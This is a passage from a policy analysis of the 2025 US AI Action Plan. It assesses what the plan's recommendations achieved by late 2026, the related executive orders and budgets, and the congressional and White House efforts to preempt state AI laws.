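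Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote most of the plan. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from shortly after he left the government, he said that by late April he had a draft about three-quarters like the final version. He spent the next two and a half months winning over the agencies. Until the last minute, each agency saw only the passages that concerned it, partly to prevent leaks. Ball also used AI to predict officials' objections. The public had sent a little over 10,000 comments, some of which he found extremely useful, such as detailed ones on power for data centers.

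Ball's office had no formal power over other agencies or control over their budgets. He therefore wrote a "should" type of document, limited to steps that agencies could take with the authority and money they already had. The plan does not bind any agency, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights* confirms, though the three executive orders that Trump signed the same day do.

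### Sorting twelve recommendations

The table sorts twelve of the plan's recommendations by the four questions about harm, enforcement, replacement and power. The quotations come from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which reproduces the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Deciding words | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| **Both camps can support** | | |
| Open-weight models | "create a supportive environment for open models" | Restricts nobody and reduces dependence on a few suppliers |
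| Adoption pilots | "rapidly deploy and test AI tools while committing to open sharing of data" | Speeds up use and produces evidence |
| Power grid | "enhance and expand the power grid" | Useful however AI develops |
| **Normal-technology program** | | |
| Model evaluations | "Evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks" | Gives officials expertise of their own |
| Interpretability and robustness | "advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" | Pays for research on how AI fails |
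| Incident response | "if systems fail, the impacts to critical services or infrastructure are minimized" | Prepares for harm in advance |
| Synthetic DNA screening | "rather than relying on voluntary attestation" | Adds a duty that someone enforces |
| Worker retraining | "fund rapid retraining for individuals impacted by AI-related job displacement" | Spends public money on people AI harms |
| **Deregulatory** | | |
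| Review of federal rules | "identify, revise, or repeal" | Proposes nothing to replace a repealed rule |
| Federal money for states | "limit funding if the state's AI regulatory regimes may hinder the effectiveness" | Gives federal officials power over state laws |
| Trade Commission cases | "modify or set-aside any that unduly burden AI innovation" | Looks at the burden on developers first |
| AI risk framework | "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" | Removes named risks and adds none |

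*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counted 103 recommendations in the plan. By August 27, 2026, the administration had completed seven and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the auditors could not verify the other 33 from public information. Most of the evidence was documents such as guidance, requests for comment and grant announcements, so "partly carried out" can mean that an agency has done little more than ask for applications.

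### What both camps can support

The plan supports open-weight models for reasons from both camps. Startups can use them without depending on one vendor, hospitals and agencies can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and researchers can study the weights. American open models might also become a global standard, which matters most to people who want to beat China. But the plan leaves whether to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer", so it has no remedy if American companies stop releasing them.

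The plan's more practical proposal is to encourage a market in which people could buy computing power for immediate or later delivery, as they buy oil. Ball's text says that companies often have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud providers, which startups and academics cannot afford. Ramzanali would instead regulate the cloud companies.

No such federal market existed by August 2026, according to the Wilson Center. Nvidia and six financial institutions had signed preliminary agreements to finance infrastructure built on Nvidia's products. These agreements may help build data centers, but they are less obviously useful to graduate students who need chips for a weekend. The National AI Research Resource, the federal pilot that shares computing power, has helped more of those users, supporting more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students.

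The plan's view of adoption is very close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. It identifies "limited and slow adoption", especially in large, established organizations, as the main bottleneck, and attributes it to distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Repealing rules might simplify regulation, but it would not supply the missing standards.

The plan's remedy is regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, usually with some rules relaxed. Participants would have to share their data and results. A hospital could test a sepsis tool on its own patients and publish how many cases the tool missed, information that would have helped customers of Epic's tool. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has since funded places to test AI in farming, transportation and disaster response, but in March 2026 the administration was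 still asking Congress to expand sandboxes.

The government has also made it easier for its own agencies to buy AI. But the Government Accountability Office found that four agencies, including the one that runs the new purchasing tools, were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases. An accelerationist might not mind, since the agencies are at least using AI. The purchases did badly by the standard of Narayanan and Kapoor, who want officials to judge AI policies partly by the evidence those policies produce.

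Improving the power grid passes the robustness test, because homes and factories can use a better grid even if AI falls short of expectations. The plan also calls for stopping power plants from closing prematurely, which people who want coal plants shut would oppose. Unusually, its grid recommendations name no agency to carry them out. The Department of Energy has nonetheless offered about $1.9 billion for transmission upgrades, and federal regulators have ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users. Neither step had visibly added transmission capacity by August 2026.

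### What came of the normal-technology provisions

The plan would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing center, evaluate American and foreign models for national security risks. It also says that "regulators should explore the use of evaluations in their application of existing law". The second provision could matter more for the normal-technology program. For example, an agency that enforces lending law could use a standard test to check whether a bank's software treats similar applicants alike.

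The center has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with its British counterpart on a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center considers evaluation one of the plan's more advanced areas but found no public record of how agencies use the results. The administration has been less open about tests of American models. CBS News reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

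Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, welcomed the evaluation system as "something akin to FDA approvals". The comparison is too generous, because the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, while the plan doesn't require developers to submit models for testing or publish the results. When the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry in September 2026, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

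The AI Action Plan describes the workings of the most advanced AI systems as "poorly understood" and recommends research on interpretability, the study of why a model behaves as it does. The Pentagon's research agency would lead the program, mainly so that the armed forces could rely on AI when lives are at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor need the same research for a different reason, since they expect it to help people catch deceptive systems. The Wilson Center's review lists no results from the program.

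The plan calls for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to add AI to the incident-response playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack. It also proposes a center where infrastructure operators could share warnings about threats to AI systems. These measures build resilience in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but they mostly cover failures of critical services and would not help someone wrongly refused a loan by a faulty program.

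The agency responsible for the playbooks has meanwhile become weaker. The administration proposed cutting its budget by about $491 million for fiscal 2026 and by at least $360 million for 2027, according to MeriTalk. Members of both parties in Congress favored a much smaller cut of $134 million for 2026, but Congress did not pass a full-year budget for the agency's department. An agency that is losing staff and relying on temporary funding can still revise a playbook, but it will find it harder to help a water utility use one.

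DNA screening is the clearest case of regulation in the plan. Laboratories can order custom DNA by mail, and suppliers that screen orders check whether the sequence belongs to something dangerous and whether the customer is legitimate. Under a 2024 framework, recipients of federal money for life-science research must use suppliers that attest to screening. The plan would have officials enforce this requirement instead of relying on suppliers' attestations. It would also have suppliers share data about suspicious customers.

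The Wilson Center found no public sign of either change, though it acknowledged that some of the work might be secret. Trump had signed an order in May 2025 giving the science office 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework, so the plan's lack of binding force doesn't easily explain the delay. Even with enforcement, a buyer without federal funding could still use a supplier that doesn't screen.

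The Labor Department announced about $50 million in grants to retrain workers quickly, published guidance on teaching people to use AI, and opened a website for AI apprenticeships. If retraining costs $5,000 a person, the grants would pay for about 10,000 people. That would be a useful trial, but it would reach only a small share of those who needed it if AI displaced workers in large numbers.

### What came of the deregulatory provisions

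The science office began the promised review of federal rules in September 2025 by asking the public which ones hindered AI. Under the plan, the White House budget office is to conduct its part of the review in line with Trump's general deregulation order, which requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. A health agency that proposed a rule requiring hospitals to report failures of AI tools would therefore have to identify ten others for repeal.

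A supporter of the normal-technology program might still welcome parts of this review. The plan targets rules that "unnecessarily" hinder AI, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have their own list of rules they consider outdated. They would want to know what protects the public afterward, which the plan leaves each agency to decide. The Wilson Center credits the administration with starting the review but does not name any federal rule repealed as a result.

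The recommendation on state funding could be sensible or punitive, depending on how officials read it. If a state bans self-driving vehicles, a federal grant to test self-driving buses there would be wasted. But an official could also claim that a state's law on companion chatbots makes its university a poor place for AI research. The plan says that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but it does not define "prudent" or "unduly restrictive".

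Route Fifty's *Trump’s AI Action Plan targets states with ‘burdensome’ regulations* (2025) reports that opponents called the clause the proposed ten-year moratorium under another name. In a statement reported by TechTarget, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports said the plan created confusion for states, including about which federal funds they might lose. The administration returned to the idea in an executive order that December.

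The plan's clearest deregulatory result came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Rytr, a small company, sold an AI writing service with a feature for generating customer reviews. In September 2024 the Commission, then under Lina Khan, alleged that the feature's "likely only use" was to flood the internet with fake reviews, as Broadband Breakfast recounts. Rytr settled, and the order barred it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

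The Commission set that order aside on December 22, 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action to carry out the plan. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two remaining commissioners wrote that the plan "requires" the review, though the plan could not legally require it. Andrew Ferguson, by then the chairman, had voted against the original order in 2024, so he might well have reversed it without the plan.

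The Commission had a serious legal argument. A company can break the law by giving others the means to deceive. The Commission said this applies when the company supplies deceptive material itself, when its product is inherently deceptive, or when it knows or should know that a customer will use the product to deceive. But the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a fake review written with Rytr, and the tool could also help an honest customer draft a real one. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that, under the same theory, the makers of pencils and typewriters would be breaking the law.

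However, Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, which is suspicious because few people have bought a thousand products they want to review. The FTC answered that the complaint did not show that Rytr knew what these users did with the text. That is a fair criticism of the complaint, but it does not explain why the users generated so many reviews.

Narayanan and Kapoor might also have found the original order too broad, because a shopping site can remove fake reviews much as an email provider filters phishing. A federal rule that took effect in October 2024 lets the Commission seek penalties from people who write or sell fake reviews, including ones made with AI. The Rytr case therefore seems to have left more protection in place than the plan's wording suggests. The Commission did not consider a narrower order, such as a cap on how many reviews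 one customer could generate, which would have dealt with the worst users and kept the feature.

The changes to the AI risk framework have taken longer. The framework is a voluntary guide from NIST that helps organizations identify and manage the risks of their AI systems. More than a year after the plan appeared, a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still described the revision as in progress.

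Deleting words from a voluntary guide doesn't remove any legal duty, but other governments sometimes rely on such guides in their own laws. Colorado's first AI act would have given companies a defense in court if they followed the latest version of the framework, so a federal edit could have changed what a company had to do to qualify for that defense. The state has since replaced that act.

### The three executive orders, and "woke AI"

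Two of the orders Trump signed with the plan concern building and selling. The order on data centers, like the plan, combines deregulation with better administration. The plan would exempt some data center projects from detailed environmental review and give reviewers AI tools to speed up their work. By August 2026, a federal program that coordinates permits had accepted its first data centers, in Richmond and in Ohio, and the Energy Department had chosen four federal sites for others. There was no evidence yet that permits took less time.

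The export order gives officials more work. Groups of companies propose packages of American chips, models and software, the Commerce Department chooses among them, and federal lenders can help foreign customers pay. By late August, the department had received 78 applications but had not publicly named a winner, according to the Wilson Center.

The third order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", fits neither camp. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) says it requires agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. The plan says developers who sell to the government must keep their systems free from "top-down ideological bias".

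A deregulator should be uneasy about this requirement because it imposes a new condition on companies, and a vague one. An official can test whether a model gets a date wrong, but people disagree about whether a summary of the abortion debate is neutral. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the requirement into contracts, which clarified the procedure but did not settle that disagreement.

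One reasonable defense of the order is that the government is a customer, and any customer may insist on accurate products. The order's main example was an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which is a real defect. A supporter of the normal-technology view could accept a requirement that a benefits chatbot give every applicant correct answers, whatever the applicant's politics.

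The order is troubling because it gives so much power to whoever defines neutrality. Developers rarely train a separate model for each customer, so a company that changes its model to keep a federal contract may change it for everyone. The order therefore gives the White House some control over models, which neither camp claims to want. A later president could use the same power to enforce the opposite idea of neutrality.

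### The case for and against the plan

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, backed a rival "People's AI Action Plan" with dozens of labor, consumer and environmental groups. The groups argued that the administration had let industry lobbyists write its policy, and that the public would face pollution, higher electricity bills and worse jobs as a result.

The criticism is strongest on economic power. The plan acknowledges that startups struggle to get computing power but does not address mergers or exclusive cloud contracts. It also omits mandatory disclosure, whistleblower protections and a legal safe harbor for outside researchers, which Narayanan and Kapoor support and AI companies might find inconvenient.

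The plan also recommends adding export controls on parts for chipmaking machines and exploring ways to track where advanced chips end up. Companies that sell these products abroad are unlikely to have asked for either measure, so calling the plan an industry wish list goes too far.

Ball defends the plan on the grounds that it gave agencies something to do. He told Statecraft that most government AI strategies only list the technology's benefits and risks. He attached two to six specific steps to each objective. He had expected critics to call the plan reckless and was surprised when it was fairly well received. Agencies then became keener to take part, and some did related work that wasn't in the plan. Specialists in AI risk also liked parts of it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) praised the recommendations on evaluation, cybersecurity and incident response.

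This is a good defense of the plan as administration, because a longer list of mandatory measures would have needed Congress and might have produced nothing. It is less persuasive as a defense of the overall policy, because a list limited to steps that need no new money will tend to omit the expensive parts of resilience.

### Whether the capacity-building half got money

The capacity-building half of the plan received only part of the money it needed. Ball chose to rely on existing budgets, which made the plan practical in July 2025 but put the recommendations at risk when the administration tried to cut those budgets.

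The testing center has done best. For fiscal 2026 it received $10 million of the $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The administration then asked for much more for 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) and Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) give slightly different figures for the request.

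| Institution | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing center | $10–11 million | $27–28 million |
| NIST as a whole | $1,847 million | $854 million |
| NIST without projects chosen by members of Congress | $1,184 million | $854 million |
| NSF | $8,750 million | $3,963 million |
| White House science office | $8 million | $8 million |

The request for the center slightly exceeds the $26 million that the Institute for Progress considers the minimum for such an office, and it would fund 34 new AI positions at NIST. But about $5 million of the increase would go to publishing evaluations and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Such evaluations may show whether a model repeats Chinese propaganda, but would not show whether it could help someone attack a hospital.

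The proposed budget would shrink the institutions around the center. NIST's total would fall 28 percent, excluding $663 million in the 2026 figure for local projects that members of Congress had added. Including those projects makes the cut 54 percent, which is misleading. The NSF would lose more than half its budget and expects it could then fund 7 percent of competitive proposals, down from 18 percent. It is supposed to help run the plan's interpretability program, but its request for AI research is lower than its 2025 spending. In April 2026, Trump dismissed all 22 members of the NSF's governing board.

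The administration would also end the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million program that helps small and medium-sized manufacturers improve their production and adopt new technology. It could help a family-owned parts supplier decide whether AI is worth buying, so closing it fits poorly with the plan's claim that slow adoption is the main bottleneck. By June 2026 the House's draft budget had restored the program but gave NIST's laboratories slightly less than the administration had requested.

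## Federal preemption of state AI laws

Through the AI Action Plan, the White House could only ask agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding money. Overriding those laws requires an act of Congress, or an agency using power that Congress has given it. Members of Congress and the White House have tried several times since May 2025 to override them. These attempts are the clearest test of how the two camps differ, because preemption can either preserve requirements on developers or remove them. If Congress replaces several state rules on AI safety plans with a single federal rule, developers still have to publish a plan, but if it only bars states from making such rules, they don't.

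People who want a single national rule for AI and people who want no rule can both support preempting state laws, but they disagree once a bill has to specify what, if anything, will replace those laws.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

The first attempt at preemption was a short provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. Section 43201 would have funded the Commerce Department to modernize its own computer systems with AI. Subsection (c), which the *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reprints, would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would not have imposed any federal duties in place of the state laws.

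The bill defined its terms broadly. DLA Piper notes that it took its definition of AI from a 2020 federal law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. An "automated decision system" was any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produced a simple output, such as a score, to replace or materially influence a human decision. An insurer's decades-old formula for turning a driving record into a risk score would seem to fit this second definition. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* listed hiring, housing and government benefits among the areas affected.

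States could still enforce laws that removed obstacles to AI, and "generally applicable" laws that treated AI like other systems with comparable functions. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the drafters also exempted laws with criminal penalties before the House passed the package by 215 votes to 214 on May 22. That exemption gave states an odd incentive to make violations crimes. For example, a state that required employers to tell applicants about screening software could not have collected a modest civil fine, but it might have kept the rule enforceable by making a violation a crime.

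Senate rules require each part of a budget bill to affect federal spending or revenue. The Senate's June 5 text therefore made the moratorium a condition of money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* points out that states could still have passed AI laws but would have had little reason to pass laws they could not enforce. A later draft attached the condition to a new $500 million, and senators disagreed about whether a state that accepted a share would also risk its part of the original $42 billion.

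Tying broadband money to state AI laws fits badly with the aim of spreading AI. A county without fast internet will make little use of AI, so withholding the money would slow diffusion in places that are already behind.

In late June Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the measure. They halved the term to five years and widened the exemptions to cover laws on child safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the count suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. But even with these concessions, they could not find a majority in a chamber their party controlled.

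### What counts as a "generally applicable" law

How much protection a moratorium removes depends largely on its exemption for generally applicable laws. Supporters could say that the law on fraud, negligence and discrimination would still apply to AI, so people would keep most of their protection. Opponents feared that courts would stop states from using many of those laws too. Lawyers could reasonably disagree because the House text did not define "generally applicable".

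One way to decide whether a state law is general is to check whether it mentions AI. A ban on discrimination by employers covers both managers and software, so it is general by this test. Another way is to look at what the law requires in practice. For example, a state civil rights agency might use an old discrimination statute to make employers test résumé-ranking software for bias. An employer could argue that the agency had created an AI rule, since nobody runs the same test on a manager who reads résumés. The agency could answer that it was only enforcing a law that applies to everyone.

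An old law that legislators have updated for AI is even harder to classify. In 2024 Tennessee amended its law on the commercial use of a person's name and likeness to protect singers from AI imitations of their voices. The right belongs to everyone, but the amendment was a response to one technology. The Cruz–Blackburn draft preserved general laws, including likeness laws, but only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A company could argue that almost any child safety rule for chatbots fails this test, because such a rule burdens chatbots more than other products.

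Courts have sometimes held that federal law overrides very general state laws. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court stopped states from using ordinary consumer protection law against misleading airfare advertisements, although that law never mentioned airlines. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it treated negligence claims over a ruptured heart catheter as state "requirements" for medical devices, which federal law overrode. The AI bills exempt general laws and the statutes in those cases did not, so the cases do not settle the question, but they give AI companies a respectable argument for preemption. A person injured by an AI product might wait years for an answer, and the company could use the doubt to negotiate a smaller settlement.

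### The defense bill and the executive order

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new preemption language. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly asked for one federal standard instead of fifty state regimes. But there was still no agreed standard, and some Republican governors objected. Negotiators left preemption out of the final bill.

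Trump issued an executive order on December 11, 2025. It called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework, but most of its instructions were for acting against state laws before Congress had passed one:

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general would create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **A list of state laws.** The Commerce Department would identify laws it considered onerous, including any that made AI models alter truthful outputs.
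- **Funding conditions.** States with such laws could lose broadband money left over after they had paid for building networks, and agencies would consider similar conditions on other grants.
- **Federal agencies.** The Federal Communications Commission would consider a disclosure standard that overrode conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission would explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices did so.

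The order also told White House advisers to write a proposal for Congress. That proposal could not recommend overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most rules on data center infrastructure, or states' own purchase and use of AI. These restrictions applied only to the proposal, though news coverage often described them as exemptions from the whole order. They did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

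A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order. EPIC's position is a little too broad as a general rule, because an agency can override state law when Congress has given it that power, but no statute clearly gives any agency that power over AI.

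Existing law also makes the task force's job difficult. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight pens, although nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. That ruling makes it harder to challenge a state like California for regulating companies beyond its borders. The funding conditions have a different weakness. Congress decides the terms on which states receive federal money, so an agency that adds its own term needs some basis for it in the statute that created the grant.

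The most visible result of Trump's order so far is in Colorado, which replaced its AI act soon after the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit and before the court ruled on whether the act was constitutional. The administration therefore got a weaker law in Colorado but no court precedent to use against other states. It was also only partly responsible for the change, since the act already faced opposition within Colorado. The order did not stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act about a week later, or California's SB 53 from taking effect on schedule.

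### The 2026 House bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. Preemption would have ended after three years, forcing Congress to return to the subject.

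In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for the federal testing center, although Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, and would "preempt" two other California laws in whole or part. Roll Call noted that the bill didn't make this distinction, since the state law would stop applying either way. The draft still contained two kinds of preemption. It would have replaced the safety laws with similar federal duties, but it had no equivalent for smaller developers of California's requirement to summarize training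 data, and it would have replaced the state's watermarking rule with voluntary standards.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current minimum into a maximum. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raised the question of where development ends and deployment begins. A state rule requiring a chatbot to respond safely to a suicidal teenager seems to regulate deployment, but a company that could comply only by retraining the model could argue that the rule regulates development.

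The White House, by contrast, was skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reports, and disclosures about catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies.

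The change probably leaves California's law on training data in force, since that law is not about catastrophes. The bill's preemption is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no end date because the bill also drops the three-year limit.

The federal duties would be stricter than those in SB 53, the California law they would replace. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safety measures continuously. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. State attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal rules.

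That last power is limited. For violations of the rules on outside assessment, a federal lawsuit would put a state's case on hold, and the state could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding result. An administration could therefore protect a company by suing it first and settling cheaply.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. The secretary would have to give reasons and justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same ground. This procedure would have addressed many of the complaints about the withdrawal of Anthropic's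 models in June. But officials could avoid it by giving another reason, such as the risk that foreign spies would gain access to a model.

The wording on general laws is simpler than in 2025 but still ambiguous. The FRONTIER Act preserves general laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers", and "target" could refer to a law's words, purpose or effect. If a family sues a developer for negligence because it skipped a safety test, the developer might cite *Riegel* and argue that a verdict would create a new testing duty. The June document included a promise to preserve common-law claims such as product liability, but the July exemptions do not name them. Adding these claims to the exemptions would remove much of the ambiguity.

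The word "new" is also ambiguous. According to Trahan's summary, the clause is aimed at SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, but California could argue that a duty in force since January 2026 is not new.

Many critics of the June draft welcomed the revision. The advocacy group Public Knowledge now backs the bill because the narrower preemption addressed its main concern, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In the same office's collection of reactions, *What They're Saying*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety plans, but the preemption clause does not depend on their being finished. If the department missed the deadline, as agencies often do, companies could have weaker obligations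 than they have now for even longer.

### The Senate talks and the November proposals

In September 2026, Majority Leader John Thune, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Cruz were negotiating a Senate bill that went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state laws. A year earlier, Cruz had tried to suspend state AI laws without putting any federal rule in their place.

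This would amount to licensing if companies had to wait for approval, but not if they could release a model unless an official objected in time. The senators had not published enough detail to tell which would apply. Supporters of preemption had offered no safety rules in exchange for it in 2025, but some were now discussing a power that both camps have opposed.

Safety and consumer groups wanted the federal duties without preemption of state laws. In a September 16 letter, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. The coalition also asked the Senate to let states add stronger rules.

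House members released two AI proposals in November, after the midterm elections. On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety plans and incident reports and give the government an emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposed federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy wanted Utah to be able to write its own safeguards. The same day, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act ahead of the full text, Targeted News Service reported.

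| Proposal | State laws it would stop | Federal rule in their place | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws on AI and automated decisions | None | 10 years |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Similar laws, with more exemptions, in states that took the money | None | 5 years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on model development | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | 3 years |
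| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Stricter duties of the same kind, and emergency suspension | No end date |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Not published | Duty of care and power to block models | Not published |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | None that are stronger than the federal rules | Safety plans, incident reports and emergency powers | Not published |

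As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action by September. When the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, any bills it has not passed will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect differing state laws to continue but think the election could lead to a federal standard. Democratic control makes another bare moratorium unlikely, but Trump could still veto a strong federal law, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

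### The case for one national rule

Thierer argued for preemption in testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2025. He warned that more than a thousand AI bills were pending and that a few large states could end up making policy for the whole country. A developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for Ohio. If California sets the strictest rule, Ohioans may get products built to satisfy legislators they did not elect.

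This argument is strongest for rules on how companies develop models, because the same model serves every state. It is weaker for rules on use, because an employer can send a notice to applicants in Colorado without sending one to applicants in Texas. Employers already follow different state rules on wages and sick leave.

Thierer also emphasizes the cost to small companies. If adapting to each state's rules costs $20,000, a company that sells in 20 states with different rules pays $400,000. That is 20 percent of revenue for a startup that earns $2 million a year, but only 0.002 percent for a company that earns $20 billion. Large companies can therefore afford a patchwork of state rules that would drive some smaller competitors out of the market.

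But the laws that Congress has most recently tried to override mainly affect large companies. SB 53's most demanding duties begin at $500 million in revenue, of which the same $400,000 would be 0.08 percent. Small companies are more likely to struggle with rules on hiring software or automated decisions, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place. The June draft would have helped small developers more by overriding California's training-data rule, which has no size threshold. The sponsors seem to have dropped that relief when they narrowed the bill to win over critics.

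The number of laws is also a poor measure of the compliance burden. If 20 states copy one law, a company can do most of the work once. Different requirements may not conflict either. For example, a developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's usual 15-day deadline. The worst problem would be one state requiring something that another forbids, and supporters of preemption would have a much stronger case if they could point to several examples of this.

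Thierer sees a moratorium as a learning period. He cites the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, in which Congress temporarily barred states from taxing internet access and from singling out online commerce for taxes. The act is a precedent for stopping states without creating a federal regulator. However, states could still raise revenue in other ways, whereas a state barred from enforcing its rule on companion chatbots might have had no other way to protect children.

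### The case for keeping state laws

Congress has passed few laws on AI harms. The main exception is the Take It Down Act, which covers nonconsensual intimate images. States have required safety plans, explanations of automated decisions, and protocols for how chatbots respond to suicidal users. The federal government does not impose equivalent requirements, so suspending the state laws without a replacement would leave a regulatory gap.

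In the Carnegie Endowment paper *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) compared AI with earlier technologies such as cars, aircraft, nuclear power and genetically modified food. They found that Congress does not typically override state law without a federal replacement, and that it rarely takes over a whole policy area. The replacement is not always strong. In 2016, Congress replaced Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food with a much weaker federal standard, though companies still had a federal rule to follow.

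Such bargains succeed once industry fears a growing number of state rules more than a federal one. Carmakers opposed California's first limits on exhaust fumes in the 1960s, then asked for national standards when New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own limits. Congress overrode the states in 1967 but let California apply for permission to keep stricter rules, and the industry found that it could accept two standards but not many.

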